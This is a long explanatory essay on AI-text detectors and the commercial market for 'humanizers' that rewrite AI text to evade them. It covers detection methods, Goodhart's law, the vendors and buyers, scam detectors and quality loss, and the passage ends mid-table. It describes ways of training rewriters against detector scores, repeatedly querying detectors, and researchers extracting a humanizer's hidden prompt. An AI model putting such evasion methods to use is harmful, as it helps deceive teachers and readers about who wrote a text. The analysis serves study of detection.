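# AI Humanizers: What a Commercial Market Shows About Optimizing Against Classifiers

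## What are AI-text detectors and humanizers?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a passage was written by a person or by a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Universities run student essays through detectors, and researchers use them to estimate how much of the text in news and books is now machine-written. An AI humanizer rewrites a language model's text so that it passes as human writing to a detector or a reader. Both products reached a wide public in 2023, within months of each other, and at least one company now offers both on the same website.

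### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is a classifier, meaning a program that sorts inputs into categories. It first computes a score for the text, and a higher score normally means that AI is the likelier author. The vendor or the customer then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text whose score reaches it. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write the two possible mistakes as probabilities. With s for the score and τ for the threshold:

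- False positive rate (FPR) = P(s ≥ τ, given that a human wrote the text)
- False negative rate (FNR) = P(s < τ, given that AI wrote the text)

The true positive rate (TPR), the share of AI texts that the detector flags, is 1 minus the FNR. In this example with invented figures, a teacher tries one detector at two thresholds on 1,000 human essays and 1,000 AI essays.

| Threshold | Human essays flagged | AI essays flagged | FPR | TPR |
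|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 50 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 5% | 90% |
| Higher | 5 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 0.5% | 70% |

At the higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags 45 fewer human writers but misses 200 more AI essays. The detector is the same in both rows. If a humanizer then rewrites the 1,000 AI essays and the detector flags only 400 of them at the lower threshold, the evasion rate is 60%.

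Equal numbers of human and AI essays are convenient for testing, but a real class may have a different mix. With 1,000 human essays and only 100 AI ones, the lower threshold produces 90 correct flags and 50 false ones, so more than a third of the flags are wrong.

A TPR is nearly meaningless without its FPR. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), a study from the detector company Pangram Labs, tested an open-source detector called RADAR on academic essays. At its default threshold, RADAR flagged 71% of the AI essays but also 52% of the human ones. With the threshold set for a 5% FPR, it caught about 3% of the AI essays. Researchers therefore usually fix the FPR first and then report the TPR, though they disagree about what the FPR should be. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) used 0.01%, or one false flag in ten thousand human texts, on the ground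 that false accusations do the most harm.

Another way to compare detectors is by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Below 0.5, human text tends to score higher than AI text. However, Hans and colleagues found that AUROC often had no correlation with the TPR at FPRs under 1%, which is where a school would want to operate.

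According to Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023), the company's software cuts a paper into overlapping segments of a few hundred words and gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1. The percentage it shows customers is the share of the text that it detects as AI-written, so "40%" does not mean a 40% chance that the student cheated. It also does not establish that AI wrote 40% of the paper. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's percentages are likewise outputs of a detector and not independent measurements of authorship.

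"AI-written" is a blurry category because a person may supply the content and use AI only to polish the wording. Some vendors now report intermediate classes. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists four classes in total for Pangram 3.0: fully human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted, and fully AI-generated. Most of the research still treats detection as a yes-or-no question.

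### Detectors that measure predictability

The detectors in use fall into two families. The first needs no labelled examples of human and AI writing, and relies instead on how language models produce text. At each step, a model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, then picks one. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fast-DetectGPT* that models favour high-probability tokens, whereas people choose words for meaning and context, without this bias. Machine text should therefore be more predictable to a language model than human text.

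The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of L tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it).

A four-word phrase whose words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 2.8, equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely words at each step. Because the phrase is so short, replacing just one of the 0.25 words with a word of probability 0.01 is enough to raise the perplexity to 6.3.

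Raw perplexity is a poor way to detect AI text because it depends as much on the subject of a text as on who wrote it. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The output had a perplexity well above the average for human writing, because capybaras and astrophysics rarely appear together. A detector has only the text, not the prompt, so it can't determine that the unusual subject came from the request. The better detectors in this family all address this by comparing the text with a baseline, but they use different baselines.

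DetectGPT compares the text with slight rewrites of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, had a second model blank out about 15% of the words and fill the gaps, roughly a hundred times over, and then computed

d = log p(original) − average of log p(rewrites).

Text generated by a model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely, and the average drop in probability is large. Small changes to human text raise its probability about as often as they lower it, so the average drop is near zero. Using this difference to detect fake news articles from a 20-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC from 0.81, for the best earlier method of this kind, to 0.95.

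Generating a hundred rewrites of each text takes a lot of computation. Fast-DetectGPT instead keeps the passage fixed, samples alternative tokens at each position, and measures how many standard deviations the actual text's log probability lies above the average alternative's. AI passages score around 3 and human ones around 0, and the computation runs about 340 times faster than the rewriting method.

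Binoculars uses two closely related language models. It divides the text's log perplexity under one model by the "cross-perplexity", which measures how surprising one model's next-token predictions are to the other. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio cancels much of the effect. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written, while DetectGPT classified it as human-written.

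All of these scores estimate whether a similar language model would be likely to produce the text, which doesn't establish who wrote it. The US Constitution scores 0.76 on Binoculars, well inside the machine range, because language models have largely memorized it. Hans and colleagues tested eleven famous texts, and three scored as machine-written. Random strings of tokens, which no person would write, scored well inside the human range. Rewording a text can therefore change its score even when the author stays the same, and the Binoculars paper states that the method offers no guarantee against a motivated adversary.

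This family of detectors does worse on newer models. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had two 2026 models rewrite passages of US federal agency prose in a stereotyped AI style, without using a humanizer. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both scored below chance, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. They tended to rank the human originals as more likely to be AI-written than the rewrites, and changing their thresholds can't fix that. The test was small, at 38 passages, and hard, because each AI text had the same content as its human original and official prose may already be fairly predictable.

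### Detectors that learn from examples

The second family consists of trained detectors. Engineers collect texts known to be written by people, often from before ChatGPT, and generate AI texts for comparison. They then train a neural network to distinguish the two, without specifying which features it should use. Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin are all trained detectors, but the categories overlap. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) describes GPTZero as a trained detector that also uses perplexity and "burstiness", the variation from one sentence to the next.

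If a detector's human training examples were all restaurant reviews and its AI examples were all essays, the network could score perfectly just by learning to tell reviews from essays. To address this, Pangram's engineers use synthetic mirrors, which Emi and Spero (2024) describe in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They have a language model write a counterpart to a human document on the same topic and at about the same length. After a first round of training, aiming for a very low FPR, they run the detector over a large body of human text, collect the documents it wrongly flags, generate mirrors of those, and train again on both.

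A trained detector relies on new texts resembling its training examples. In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues objected that such detectors overfit to the topics in their training data and need retraining for every new language model. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) still lists unfamiliar styles as the main weakness of trained detectors, and surface changes of wording as the weakness of predictability-based ones. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram mostly classified text from base models as human. This suggests that they detect traces of instruction tuning (the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) rather than something common to all machine text. That fits what is public about the training data, since Masrour and colleagues deliberately left base models out of the data for their own detector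 because few people use these models and their output is worse.

The dependence on examples also helps the vendor. When a trained detector misses a kind of text, engineers can collect more of it and retrain the detector. They can't do this with Binoculars, which has no training set. The commercially important detectors therefore keep changing, and a humanizer that beats one this month may not beat it next month.

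A third approach is watermarking, in which the company that runs a language model biases the model's word choices to create a hidden statistical pattern that a matching program can find later. Unlike the two families above, watermarking requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

### How it began, in 2023

After GPTZero went viral in January 2023, many other companies launched their own detectors (*Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education*, 2023). The first serious challenge to these detectors came in March, when Krishna, Song and colleagues introduced DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They trained it on foreign novels with more than one English translation, since two translations of the same paragraph are natural paraphrases of each other. DIPPER could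 rewrite whole paragraphs, and users could control how much it changed the vocabulary and the order of the content.

They then passed AI texts through DIPPER once each and set every detector to a 1% false positive rate, which they thought was probably too high for practical use. On text from GPT-2, DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 70.3% to 4.6%, GPTZero's from 13.9% to 1.2%, and that of OpenAI's own classifier from 21.6% to 14.8%. Watermark detection fell from 100% to 57.2%, which was still the highest rate.

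GPTZero and the OpenAI classifier missed most AI text even before it was paraphrased, and DetectGPT caught only 14.3% of the unparaphrased output of a larger model, OPT-13B. Paraphrasing was therefore only part of the reason these detectors failed. OpenAI withdrew its classifier that July for low accuracy.

Masrour and colleagues credit the DIPPER result with setting off the wave of commercial humanizers. They offer no evidence for this, but the dates are consistent with it. Undetectable AI, one of the best-known tools, launched in May 2023. By October, the company had issued a press release announcing version 3 and claiming that it could bypass the detectors Turnitin, GPTZero and Originality (Undetectable AI, 2023).

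The 2023 detection rates are out of date. When Jabarian and Imas audited detectors in August 2025, using text from that year's AI models, GPTZero missed at most 7% of the AI passages in any genre and wrongly flagged under 3% of the human ones. Pangram did better. They tuned each detector's threshold on the same texts they used to test it, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they are, but such tuning could not have made the March 2023 version of GPTZero perform this well. They expected the figures to keep changing in what they called a continuous technical arms race.

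### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A detector's customer wants to know who wrote a text. The detector cannot measure that directly, so it provides a score as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the customer cares about. As the Constitution example shows, a proxy can be wrong even when nobody is trying to fool the detector.

Optimization pressure arises when someone repeatedly selects or trains outputs for a better score. If someone generates a thousand rewrites of one AI essay, most might score as AI and a few as human because of some accident of wording. If they keep only those few, the score is wrong for every version they keep, since AI still wrote the essay. The score was informative about ordinary text only because nobody had selected that text for its score.

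More generally, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A stronger version is over-optimization, where someone pushes a proxy so far that what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Humanizer sellers face this problem too, because a "human" score is a proxy for natural prose, and past some point a rewrite may score higher but be less readable.

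How much pressure a classifier comes under depends on how people use its output. The same classifier can serve as a monitor, if it flags outputs and nobody uses its score in training, or as a reward, if engineers train a model to raise its score. A university that runs Turnitin on essays is using it as a monitor. Masrour and colleagues describe earlier research that used a detector as a reward. The researchers paired AI texts that the detector flagged with ones it missed, then trained a language model to prefer the ones it missed.

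They also attacked their own detector. They took outputs of high-quality humanizers that had evaded it, paired each with the AI text it came from, and trained GPT-4o on the pairs to make a new humanizer. They think real humanizers are developed in a similar way. The detector's TPR fell from 100% to 93.2% at its default threshold and stayed at 100% at a 5% FPR. That is a good result for the detector, but the attack was mild because they selected examples once, trained once, and never gave the new humanizer feedback on its own outputs. A seller with a subscription to a commercial detector can repeat the process as often as is profitable.

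A detector's maker may intend it only as a monitor, but only partly controls whether it also becomes a reward, because anyone who can see the scores can train against them.

### An experiment that nobody designed

Researchers can study optimization pressure in a laboratory, where they decide how much to apply and when to stop. The humanizer market offers a natural experiment, in which the factor of interest varies for reasons outside the researchers' control and they compare the outcomes. The classic example is John Snow's study of cholera in London in the 1850s. Two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets, one of them from a cleaner stretch of the Thames, and Snow compared the deaths among their customers.

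Many firms sell humanizers, and they use different methods for the same task. Their tools also face several detectors at once, which allows a test of transfer, the extent to which text that beats one detector also beats others. Public leaderboards, as Wang and colleagues describe them, run 11 to 14 humanizers every month on a fixed set of AI-written texts and publish the rewrites with scores from five to seven commercial detectors. The October 2026 cycle of one leaderboard put 33 texts through 11 tools and collected seven detector scores for each of the 363 rewrites. Because every tool starts from the same 33 texts, differences between the tools' scores cannot come from easier or harder source material.

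The detectors differ enough to be worth comparing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a check on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero's labels matched Pangram's on 88% of them. GPTZero labelled 108 of Pangram's 500 AI articles as human, but only 10 of Pangram's 500 human articles as AI or mixed.

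Results also vary over time, because detectors and humanizers are both updated. Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, a page of release notes, lists an update against paraphrasing tools on 6 December 2023 and one against "AI bypasser tools", its name for humanizers, on 27 August 2025, with further changes to the model in October 2025 and February 2026. These updates do not change old reports, so an essay keeps its original score unless someone resubmits it. Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026 and had reached version 4.1 by November. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that version 3.3 was better at detecting humanized text. Undetectable AI went from version 3 in October 2023 to version 11 by the summer of 2026.

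Detector and humanizer versions aren't randomly assigned, and each side changes its product partly in response to the other, so a fall in evasion after a detector update may have more than one cause.

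## Who sells humanizers, who buys them, and what are they paid to achieve?

Nobody has an audited count of humanizers or their users. The closest thing to a census is *Dramaturgies Of Deception* (Roe, Perkins and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 55 humanizer sites through a systematic web search. It used a rubric (a fixed list of things to look for) to assess how each site presented itself, and closely analyzed the text and images of three sites. The title refers to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a performance.

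The sites were easy to find, seemed to do much the same job, and offered free and paid versions. They tended not to mention misconduct, and they presented humanizing as a sensible response to surveillance and to detectors that make mistakes. They also advertised advanced technology and hinted that universities and corporations approved of them. Roe and colleagues chose the three sites deliberately rather than at random, so the details about sales language may not hold for the other 52.

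There may also be fewer independent products than sites. Bao and colleagues name 16 commercial humanizers but list only 13 different web addresses for them. HIX Bypass and HIX.AI share one, for example, as do StealthWriter and Rewritify. Some of this may be copying error, but brands do sometimes share an engine. According to the payments company Stripe, Undetectable AI charges other companies to build its humanizer into their own products. If two brands on a leaderboard run the same engine, the natural experiment should count their scores as one result.

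NBC News reported in January 2026 that 43 humanizers had a combined 33.9 million website visits in a single month, an average of about 790,000 each. The web-traffic firm Similarweb (2026) estimated that one of these tools' sites, humanizeai.pro, ranked 7,311th among websites worldwide that February. The average visit to the site lasted 2 minutes and 19 seconds, and about 65% of visits ended after a single page. A visit is therefore weak evidence that someone humanized text, and one student may account for many visits.

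The vendors' own user totals are even harder to interpret. Jim Shimabukuro, an editor who wrote a guide to the market in 2026 with ChatGPT's help, cites a September 2023 press release in which Undetectable AI claimed two million active users. Stripe's undated customer story about the company gives a number above 18 million. Neither figure shows how many people pay. QuillBot's parent company claims more than 30 million monthly users, but that total covers a suite of writing tools, and many of those users may never have opened the humanizer.

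### The sellers

Products called "humanizers" have quite different stated purposes. The table gives some of the vendors' own descriptions and prices that Shimabukuro collected.

| Product | What the vendor says it is for | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable AI | Making text "score as human" | From $9.99 a month for 10,000 words |
| QuillBot | More natural, readable language | Free up to 125 words, unlimited with Premium |
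| Grammarly | Clarity, coherence and tone | Free basic tool, full features with Pro |
| Academic Humanizer | Editing papers and grant proposals | Free, but requires an AI assistant |

Undetectable AI openly sells a way to evade AI detectors. The listing site Toolradar checked the company's prices in October 2026 and found the same $9.99 plan, or $5 a month for customers who pay for a year. Stripe describes a different set of ten tiers, from $14.99 for 15,000 words a month to $209 for 380,000. For a customer who uses the full allowance, these plans all cost between 50 cents and a dollar per thousand words, or one to two dollars for a student's 2,000-word essay.

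Every Undetectable AI plan also includes unlimited use of a detector and an "auto typer", according to Toolradar. The Next Web explains that autotypers enter finished text into a document over several hours, with fake typos and deletions, so that the document's history looks like a real writing session. Customers are therefore buying protection against teachers who look at drafts, as well as against classifiers.

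The company also offers a money-back guarantee if a detector flags its output as not human, according to 10Web, a website-building company that lists the tool. The guarantee's value depends on its terms and conditions. The seller would have a strong reason to beat Turnitin if it had to refund everyone whose essay Turnitin flagged, but the guarantee would cost it almost nothing if only its own detector counted.

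According to Stripe's story, Undetectable AI's gross payment volume grew by 210% over twelve months and its gross profit by 48%. If both figures cover the whole business, the company kept less than half as much gross profit per dollar of sales as it had a year earlier. Stripe doesn't explain why profit grew more slowly than sales. Competition may have pushed prices down, but higher computing costs or something else could also be the cause.

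The writing suites sell the same kind of product but describe it as style editing. QuillBot urges users to follow their institution's rules, and Grammarly says its humanizer is not intended to bypass detectors. Scribbr, which also sells writing tools, concedes that detectors may be less likely to flag its rewrites but says its focus is on "writing quality and readability, not evading detection". These statements are hard to reconcile with some of the features. The education blogger Joanne Jacobs quotes a New York Times report that Grammarly's app lets students scan for phrases that could set off AI detectors and replace them. Improving readability alone would not require identifying those phrases.

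Some sellers put their name on technology that other firms run. Undetectable AI offers its humanizer "white-label", meaning that customers can sell it under their own brand. Entrepreneur's promotional article *Your AI-Powered Writing Doesn’t Have to Sound Like AI* advertises Undetectable Humanizer, which gives access to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Buyers get a lifetime plan with 100,000 words a month, but they need a paid ChatGPT account to buy the credits it runs on. The seller may contribute little more than templates and instructions for somebody else's model.

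Jie Ding, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Minnesota, released Academic Humanizer on 20 June 2026 as a free set of written guidelines. A general-purpose AI system follows them when it edits a paper or grant proposal. The guidelines cover habits of AI prose and include an instruction to add support where a claim goes further than the evidence. Three weeks after the project's creation, 347 people had starred it on GitHub, the code-sharing site, according to SourcePulse's *academic-humanizer*. Users don't need a dedicated website, because they can paste the guidelines into whichever AI model they prefer.

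Nature reported on the resulting dispute on 7 July, and Shimabukuro summarizes its findings. The project's page originally offered to "strip the AI tells without casualizing". After Nature asked about the wording, it was changed to emphasize clarity and voice. Ding calls the tool an editing aid and says that where a journal requires disclosure, the ethical failure lies in not disclosing. Michael Lauer, who formerly oversaw external grants at the US National Institutes of Health, told Nature that using a humanizer to evade detection would be serious misconduct. The two positions are compatible, since both depend on what the user intends and discloses. Changing the project's description settles little, because honest and dishonest users still get the same guidelines.

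### The buyers

Students are the most visible customers. Masrour and colleagues, who work for a detector company, say sellers market humanizers primarily to them. According to *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, large technology companies and small start-ups both use social media to promote tools for tricking teachers and detectors. The report also cites surveys in which about two-thirds of American students regularly use AI for schoolwork. These students are all potential customers, but many use AI in ways their teachers allow.

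Marketers buy humanizers to protect their web traffic. Companies use AI to write web pages and articles meant to rank well in search results, and they worry that search engines and social media sites can use detectors to crack down on AI content. Stripe's account of Undetectable AI presents higher rankings as one of the product's benefits. No teacher or examiner will study these pages, and a company may not care whether readers suspect AI as long as the pages keep their traffic.

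Other users want better prose. Misha Teplitskiy of the University of Michigan told Nature that tools like Academic Humanizer can help reduce the disadvantage for scientists who write in a second language. Francisco Maria Calisto, a health-informatics researcher in Lisbon, said he used Academic Humanizer mainly for e-mail and code documentation, which people are unlikely to check with a detector.

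Finally, some buyers are afraid of a false accusation. Moorhouse and Jia (2026), in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, write that some universities in Hong Kong set a detector score above which students may face disciplinary action, but don't always explain to students how they use it. Students see cases of false flags on social media, and they know that detectors have a reputation for making more mistakes with non-native writers. An abstract listed by the Social Science Research Council describes humanizers as "compliance mechanisms" that people use to get under an institution's limit on the percentage of AI text.

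This fear has some basis. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, detectors flagged abstracts with only light AI editing far more often than AI rewrites run through a humanizer. A student who wrote an essay and had AI fix the grammar could therefore lower the risk of an accusation by paying for a humanizer. Students who used no AI have less to gain if the detector has a low false positive rate, but they can't verify that rate themselves.

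The share of customers in each of these groups is unknown. Sellers don't break down their user totals by motive, and students who hide their AI use have little reason to admit it in a survey. The purchases also look much the same to the seller, because in each case someone pastes in a text and gets back a different one, hoping for a better detector score.

### What the buyer can check

A student who buys a humanizer wants the essay to pass whatever check the university runs, but usually can't try that check before buying. Turnitin sells its detector to institutions, and an instructor may run it weeks after the student has paid for the rewrite.

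Pangram says that most humanizers include their own detector, which shows the student that the rewritten text no longer looks like AI. Pangram sells a competing detector and has an interest in making these scores look worthless, but it is easy to confirm from the sellers' plans that they include detectors. *How Students Try to Avoid AI Detection* (Goldstein, 2025), by another Pangram employee, describes students who edit an essay and test it against free public detectors until it passes. Jabarian and Imas found that detectors differ widely in how well they detect humanized text, so passing one is limited evidence that the text will pass another.

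In a hypothetical example, humanizer A gets 95% of AI essays past a free detector but only 30% past the university's detector, while humanizer B gets 60% past each. A student who tries both and checks the results with the free detector will choose A, even though B would get past the university's detector twice as often. If most customers choose this way, A makes more money, and sellers have more reason to spend their engineering budgets on beating free detectors than on beating the ones universities use.

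The free trial strengthens this effect. When trial users of Undetectable AI run out of credits, the company offers them a one-click paid subscription. They can face that choice minutes after seeing their first rewrite and its score. A student may not learn how Turnitin scored the text until the end of term, and may never learn if the instructor doesn't raise it. A marketer whose page falls in the search rankings has even less evidence about whether the rewrite worked, because a page can fall for many reasons.

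Late feedback also makes it hard to assign blame. If the university flags an essay, the humanizer may have been poor from the start, or Turnitin may have updated its model since the last customer avoided detection. A student who complains in public has to admit to using the tool. Bad products can therefore survive longer than they would if every customer learned the result the same day.

Some buyers may also be unable to judge the quality of the text. GPTZero warns that humanizers can soften claims or swap in less exact synonyms. A buyer who wrote the original text might notice these changes, but one who submitted a prompt and never learned the subject may not. The detector score shown next to the text is easy to understand, so a seller has less to lose from damaging the meaning than from a bad score.

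Sellers also have reasons to make humanizers that work against detectors the customer doesn't see at the point of sale. Subscriptions have to be renewed, customers talk to each other, and a refund guarantee with generous terms would make the seller pay for failures. Sellers also advertise success against named detectors, including Turnitin, and customers will eventually find out if these claims are false. Humanizers may therefore work against other detectors despite the incentive to optimize for the visible one, and a score shown at the point of sale is poor evidence of whether they do.

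Some buyers can check their text with the same detector that will be used to judge it. If a professor uses GPTZero, a student can use it too, and the New York Times report that Jacobs quotes describes TikTok videos on how to preview the professor's check and then modify the paper. Moorhouse and Jia found that, for a few dollars, students can also buy a report from the same proprietary tool that their university uses, through sellers on popular e-commerce sites. Nobody has explained how these sellers get access to a tool that is supposed to be available only to institutions.

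Some students submit the same assignment to these services several times, changing it between attempts until the score falls to a level they consider safe. They are optimizing by hand against the detector that will score their final essay. Moorhouse and Jia say that many sellers raise their prices during assessment periods. Customers also complain in reviews that the tool archived their drafts, and that the university's system then treated the final essay as plagiarized from an earlier draft.

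Moorhouse and Jia base their account on conversations and on what they saw for sale, so the size of this trade is unknown. Still, their account casts doubt on whether a vendor can protect a detector by controlling who buys it. Restricting access makes each query slower and more expensive, which probably reduces the pressure on the detector. But at a few dollars a report, a student can afford several attempts, and a humanizer company could afford thousands.

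### Selling both sides

Undetectable AI sells access to a detector alongside its humanizer, and the writing suites do the same. Grammarly's parent company, now called Superhuman, already had a humanizer, a detector and a tool called Authorship, which records how someone wrote a document. In June 2026, it announced that it had agreed to acquire GPTZero.

Superhuman presented the deal as part of an "authenticity layer" for readers and writers. Its announcement didn't mention its own humanizer, although GPTZero's warning about what humanizers do to precision applies to that product too. The announcement did acknowledge that one detector may flag a sentence that another doesn't. BetaKit's *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero* reports that Superhuman expects GPTZero's expertise to give a more reliable picture.

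GPTZero already did more than detect AI text before the deal. The Next Web reports that it can write a complete paper with citations, and that a marketer had created a fake teaching assistant on TikTok to promote it to students. Tech Brew reports that Grammarly tells students to use AI "responsibly" while running TikTok advertisements for its editing features. The company sells to both sides of the race between detection and evasion, and Tech Brew quotes its head of education calling that race "ultimately, a dead end".

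One concern about firms that sell both a detector and a humanizer is that they can make money by flagging more text, including text that a person wrote, because people whose text is flagged have a reason to buy the humanizer. A company like Superhuman has a strong reason not to do this. It says it serves 3,000 educational institutions, and a university that discovers many false accusations can cancel its contract. A site that offers a free detector only to attract individual customers has no such contract to lose.

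The other concern, a technical one, is that a firm that owns a detector could use it to train a humanizer that the detector misses. The firm can query its detector without limit, at little cost and with access to its internal workings. Such a humanizer would make the company more useful to students who want to hide AI use. The firm could also train the detector on the humanizer's output, which would improve the detector and make the company more useful to schools. The choice depends on where the firm's revenue comes from, which an outsider can't determine from a joint product page. An independent test of the humanizer against the firm's own detector and several unrelated ones would be more informative.

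### Detectors that flag everything

The commercial concern has already come true among low-end detectors. For *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanize' scam* (2026), Agence France-Presse fact-checkers tested JustDone AI, TextGuard and Refinely on human-written samples in Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and English. The tools flagged every sample as having high AI content, including passages from a Hungarian classic published in 1916. They also flagged nonsensical text.

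JustDone rated a human-written report about the US-Iran war 88% AI. It then offered to remove the traces of AI, displayed a message that it was humanizing the text, and asked for up to $9.99 to show the result. TextGuard and Refinely also tried to sell fixes for text they had falsely flagged. Debora Weber-Wulff, a German academic who studies detection tools, told AFP that these were scams rather than detectors, and that their rewrites often replace ordinary terms with nonsensical ones.

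TextGuard's support team replied that its results "are considered accurate within our technology". JustDone said that no detector is 100% accurate, and that its free version may be less precise because high demand led it to use a lighter model. A lighter model could explain some errors, but AFP also found that JustDone and Refinely seemed to keep producing results without an internet connection, and high demand on a company's servers can't affect a program that isn't contacting them. AFP suggested that the results may be scripted. If so, there is no classifier to optimize against, and the seller can show a lower score after payment whatever the rewrite contains.

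AFP selected three sites, so its findings can't be used to estimate how common the practice is, but the sites' sales methods resemble those that Roe and colleagues catalogued. Two of the sites claimed users at top institutions such as Cornell University, and Cornell told AFP it has no established relations with AI detector companies.

The false scores have also affected people who never tried to buy a rewrite. Earlier in 2026, pro-government influencers in Hungary cited screenshots from JustDone as evidence when they claimed that AI had written an entire document about the opposition's election campaign.

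## What does a humanizer do to a text, and what is lost?

A humanizer has to change a text enough to lower its detector score while keeping it usable for the buyer. Some tools substitute words according to fixed rules, some have a general-purpose language model rewrite the text, and others use a model trained specifically for rewriting. One product may combine several of these methods, and each damages the text in a different way.

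### Three ways to rewrite a text

Word substitution is the oldest method. Pangram (2025) notes that programs called word spinners swapped words for synonyms to disguise plagiarism before AI writing tools existed. A synonym that ignores context can ruin a fixed expression, and researchers call the results tortured phrases. Examples include "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "bosom peril" for breast cancer. Pangram heard of a student essay about "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr." Such phrases don't prove that someone used a humanizer, because people writing in a second language sometimes pick the wrong synonym too.

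Some tools also apply fixed rules to punctuation. Pangram's *AI Humanizers* (2026) describes an unnamed tool that removed all 164 hyphens from a set of 194 texts, often replacing them with commas. It changed the dates of a French intervention in Mexico from "1861-1867" to "1861, 1867", which looks like two separate years. Other tools delete the spaces between sentences or insert odd characters, neither of which helps the reader.

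In the second method, a general-purpose model rewrites the text according to instructions. Masrour and colleagues got one popular humanizer to output its hidden instructions, which called for a conversational tone and "a reasonable approximation of the full meaning" of the input. Academic Humanizer, Jie Ding's set of free guidelines, also works this way. So does a plugin for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes. The plugin gives the model a list of signs of AI writing to avoid, which Wikipedia's volunteers had compiled to help people spot such writing.

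The third method is to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the desired rewriting. DIPPER and the humanizer that Masrour and colleagues trained to attack their own detector are both fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned model learns whatever its examples have in common. If a developer chose the examples only because they got past a detector, the selection does not favour rewrites that keep dates or definitions intact.

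Masrour and colleagues found that humanizers built on language models stick less closely to the original than rule-based ones. A word spinner usually keeps the sentences in order with roughly the same content, and its errors are in individual words. A language model may reword whole paragraphs, delete sentences it treats as redundant, or add new ones. Its sentences sound better, but the reader has less reason to trust that the original contained the same claims. Bao and colleagues warn that a model told to imitate a sample of human writing may make up content.

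In one example from Pangram's 2026 article, a humanizer's rewrite of a biography of the Ugandan boxer Justin Juuko falsely described him as a two-time world champion. Another tool changed "heterogeneous information networks" to "varied information networks" but kept the abbreviation HIN, which no longer matched. A third removed the explanation that campomelic dysplasia is a rare genetic skeletal disorder and went straight to its treatment. Pangram chose these examples to show how bad humanizers are, so they illustrate the kinds of error but not how often each occurs.

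### How the wording shifts

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* measured the typical effect of one well-known tool, version 11 of Undetectable AI. The study ran 642 published abstracts and three AI rewrites of each through the tool, 2,568 texts in all, and compared the averages before and after.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 180 | 229 |
| Words per sentence | 23.6 | 28.4 |
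| Words with ten or more characters | 18.4% | 13.8% |
| Words on the Academic Word List | 15.7% | 12.1% |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 70.0% | 60.5% |
| Words containing a digit | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The Academic Word List is a standard list of 570 words common in scholarly writing, such as "analyse". The share of distinct words, a simple measure of lexical variety, fell in 93% of the texts, and the share of long words fell in 88%.

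The percentages of long and academic words fell mainly because the texts got longer. Multiplying the averages gives about 33 long words per text before humanizing and 32 after, and about 28 academic words both times, while the average text gained some 49 other words. Length also partly explains the drop in lexical variety, since longer texts repeat common words like "the" and "of" more often. By the same rough calculation, the number of distinct words rose from about 126 to 139. The typical abstract ended up with more words and longer sentences, and was not obviously simpler.

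Individual texts could change much more. The researchers used a fixed rule to pick the recent abstract whose detector scores fell furthest. The abstract grew from 129 words to 311, its sentences reached an average of 62 words, and its share of academic words fell from 25% to under 1%.

The more a text's shares of long, academic and distinct words fell, the more its Pangram and GPTZero scores tended to fall. The Spearman correlations were between about 0.30 and 0.40, on a scale that runs from −1 (the two rankings are opposite) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (the rankings are the same). The researchers suggest that the humanizer works largely by diluting the academic and technical wording that detectors treat as a sign of AI. That may be right, but the correlations could also arise because texts with high scores tended to start with more long and academic words, so their scores and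 their shares of those words both had further to fall. A direct test would change only the vocabulary and then run the detectors again.

The study tested one tool at one setting, and only on abstracts, which are unusually dense. Its measurements also don't show whether the tool preserved the content. The share of words with digits stayed the same, but it would have done so even if the tool had replaced every number with a wrong one.

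### How readable is the result?

In the widest comparison of writing quality, published in January 2025, Masrour and colleagues read several samples from each of 19 humanizers and paraphrasers. They sorted the tools into three tiers by how fluent and faithful the rewrites were, ignoring how well they evaded detectors.

| Tier | Tools | Typical result | Fluency win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
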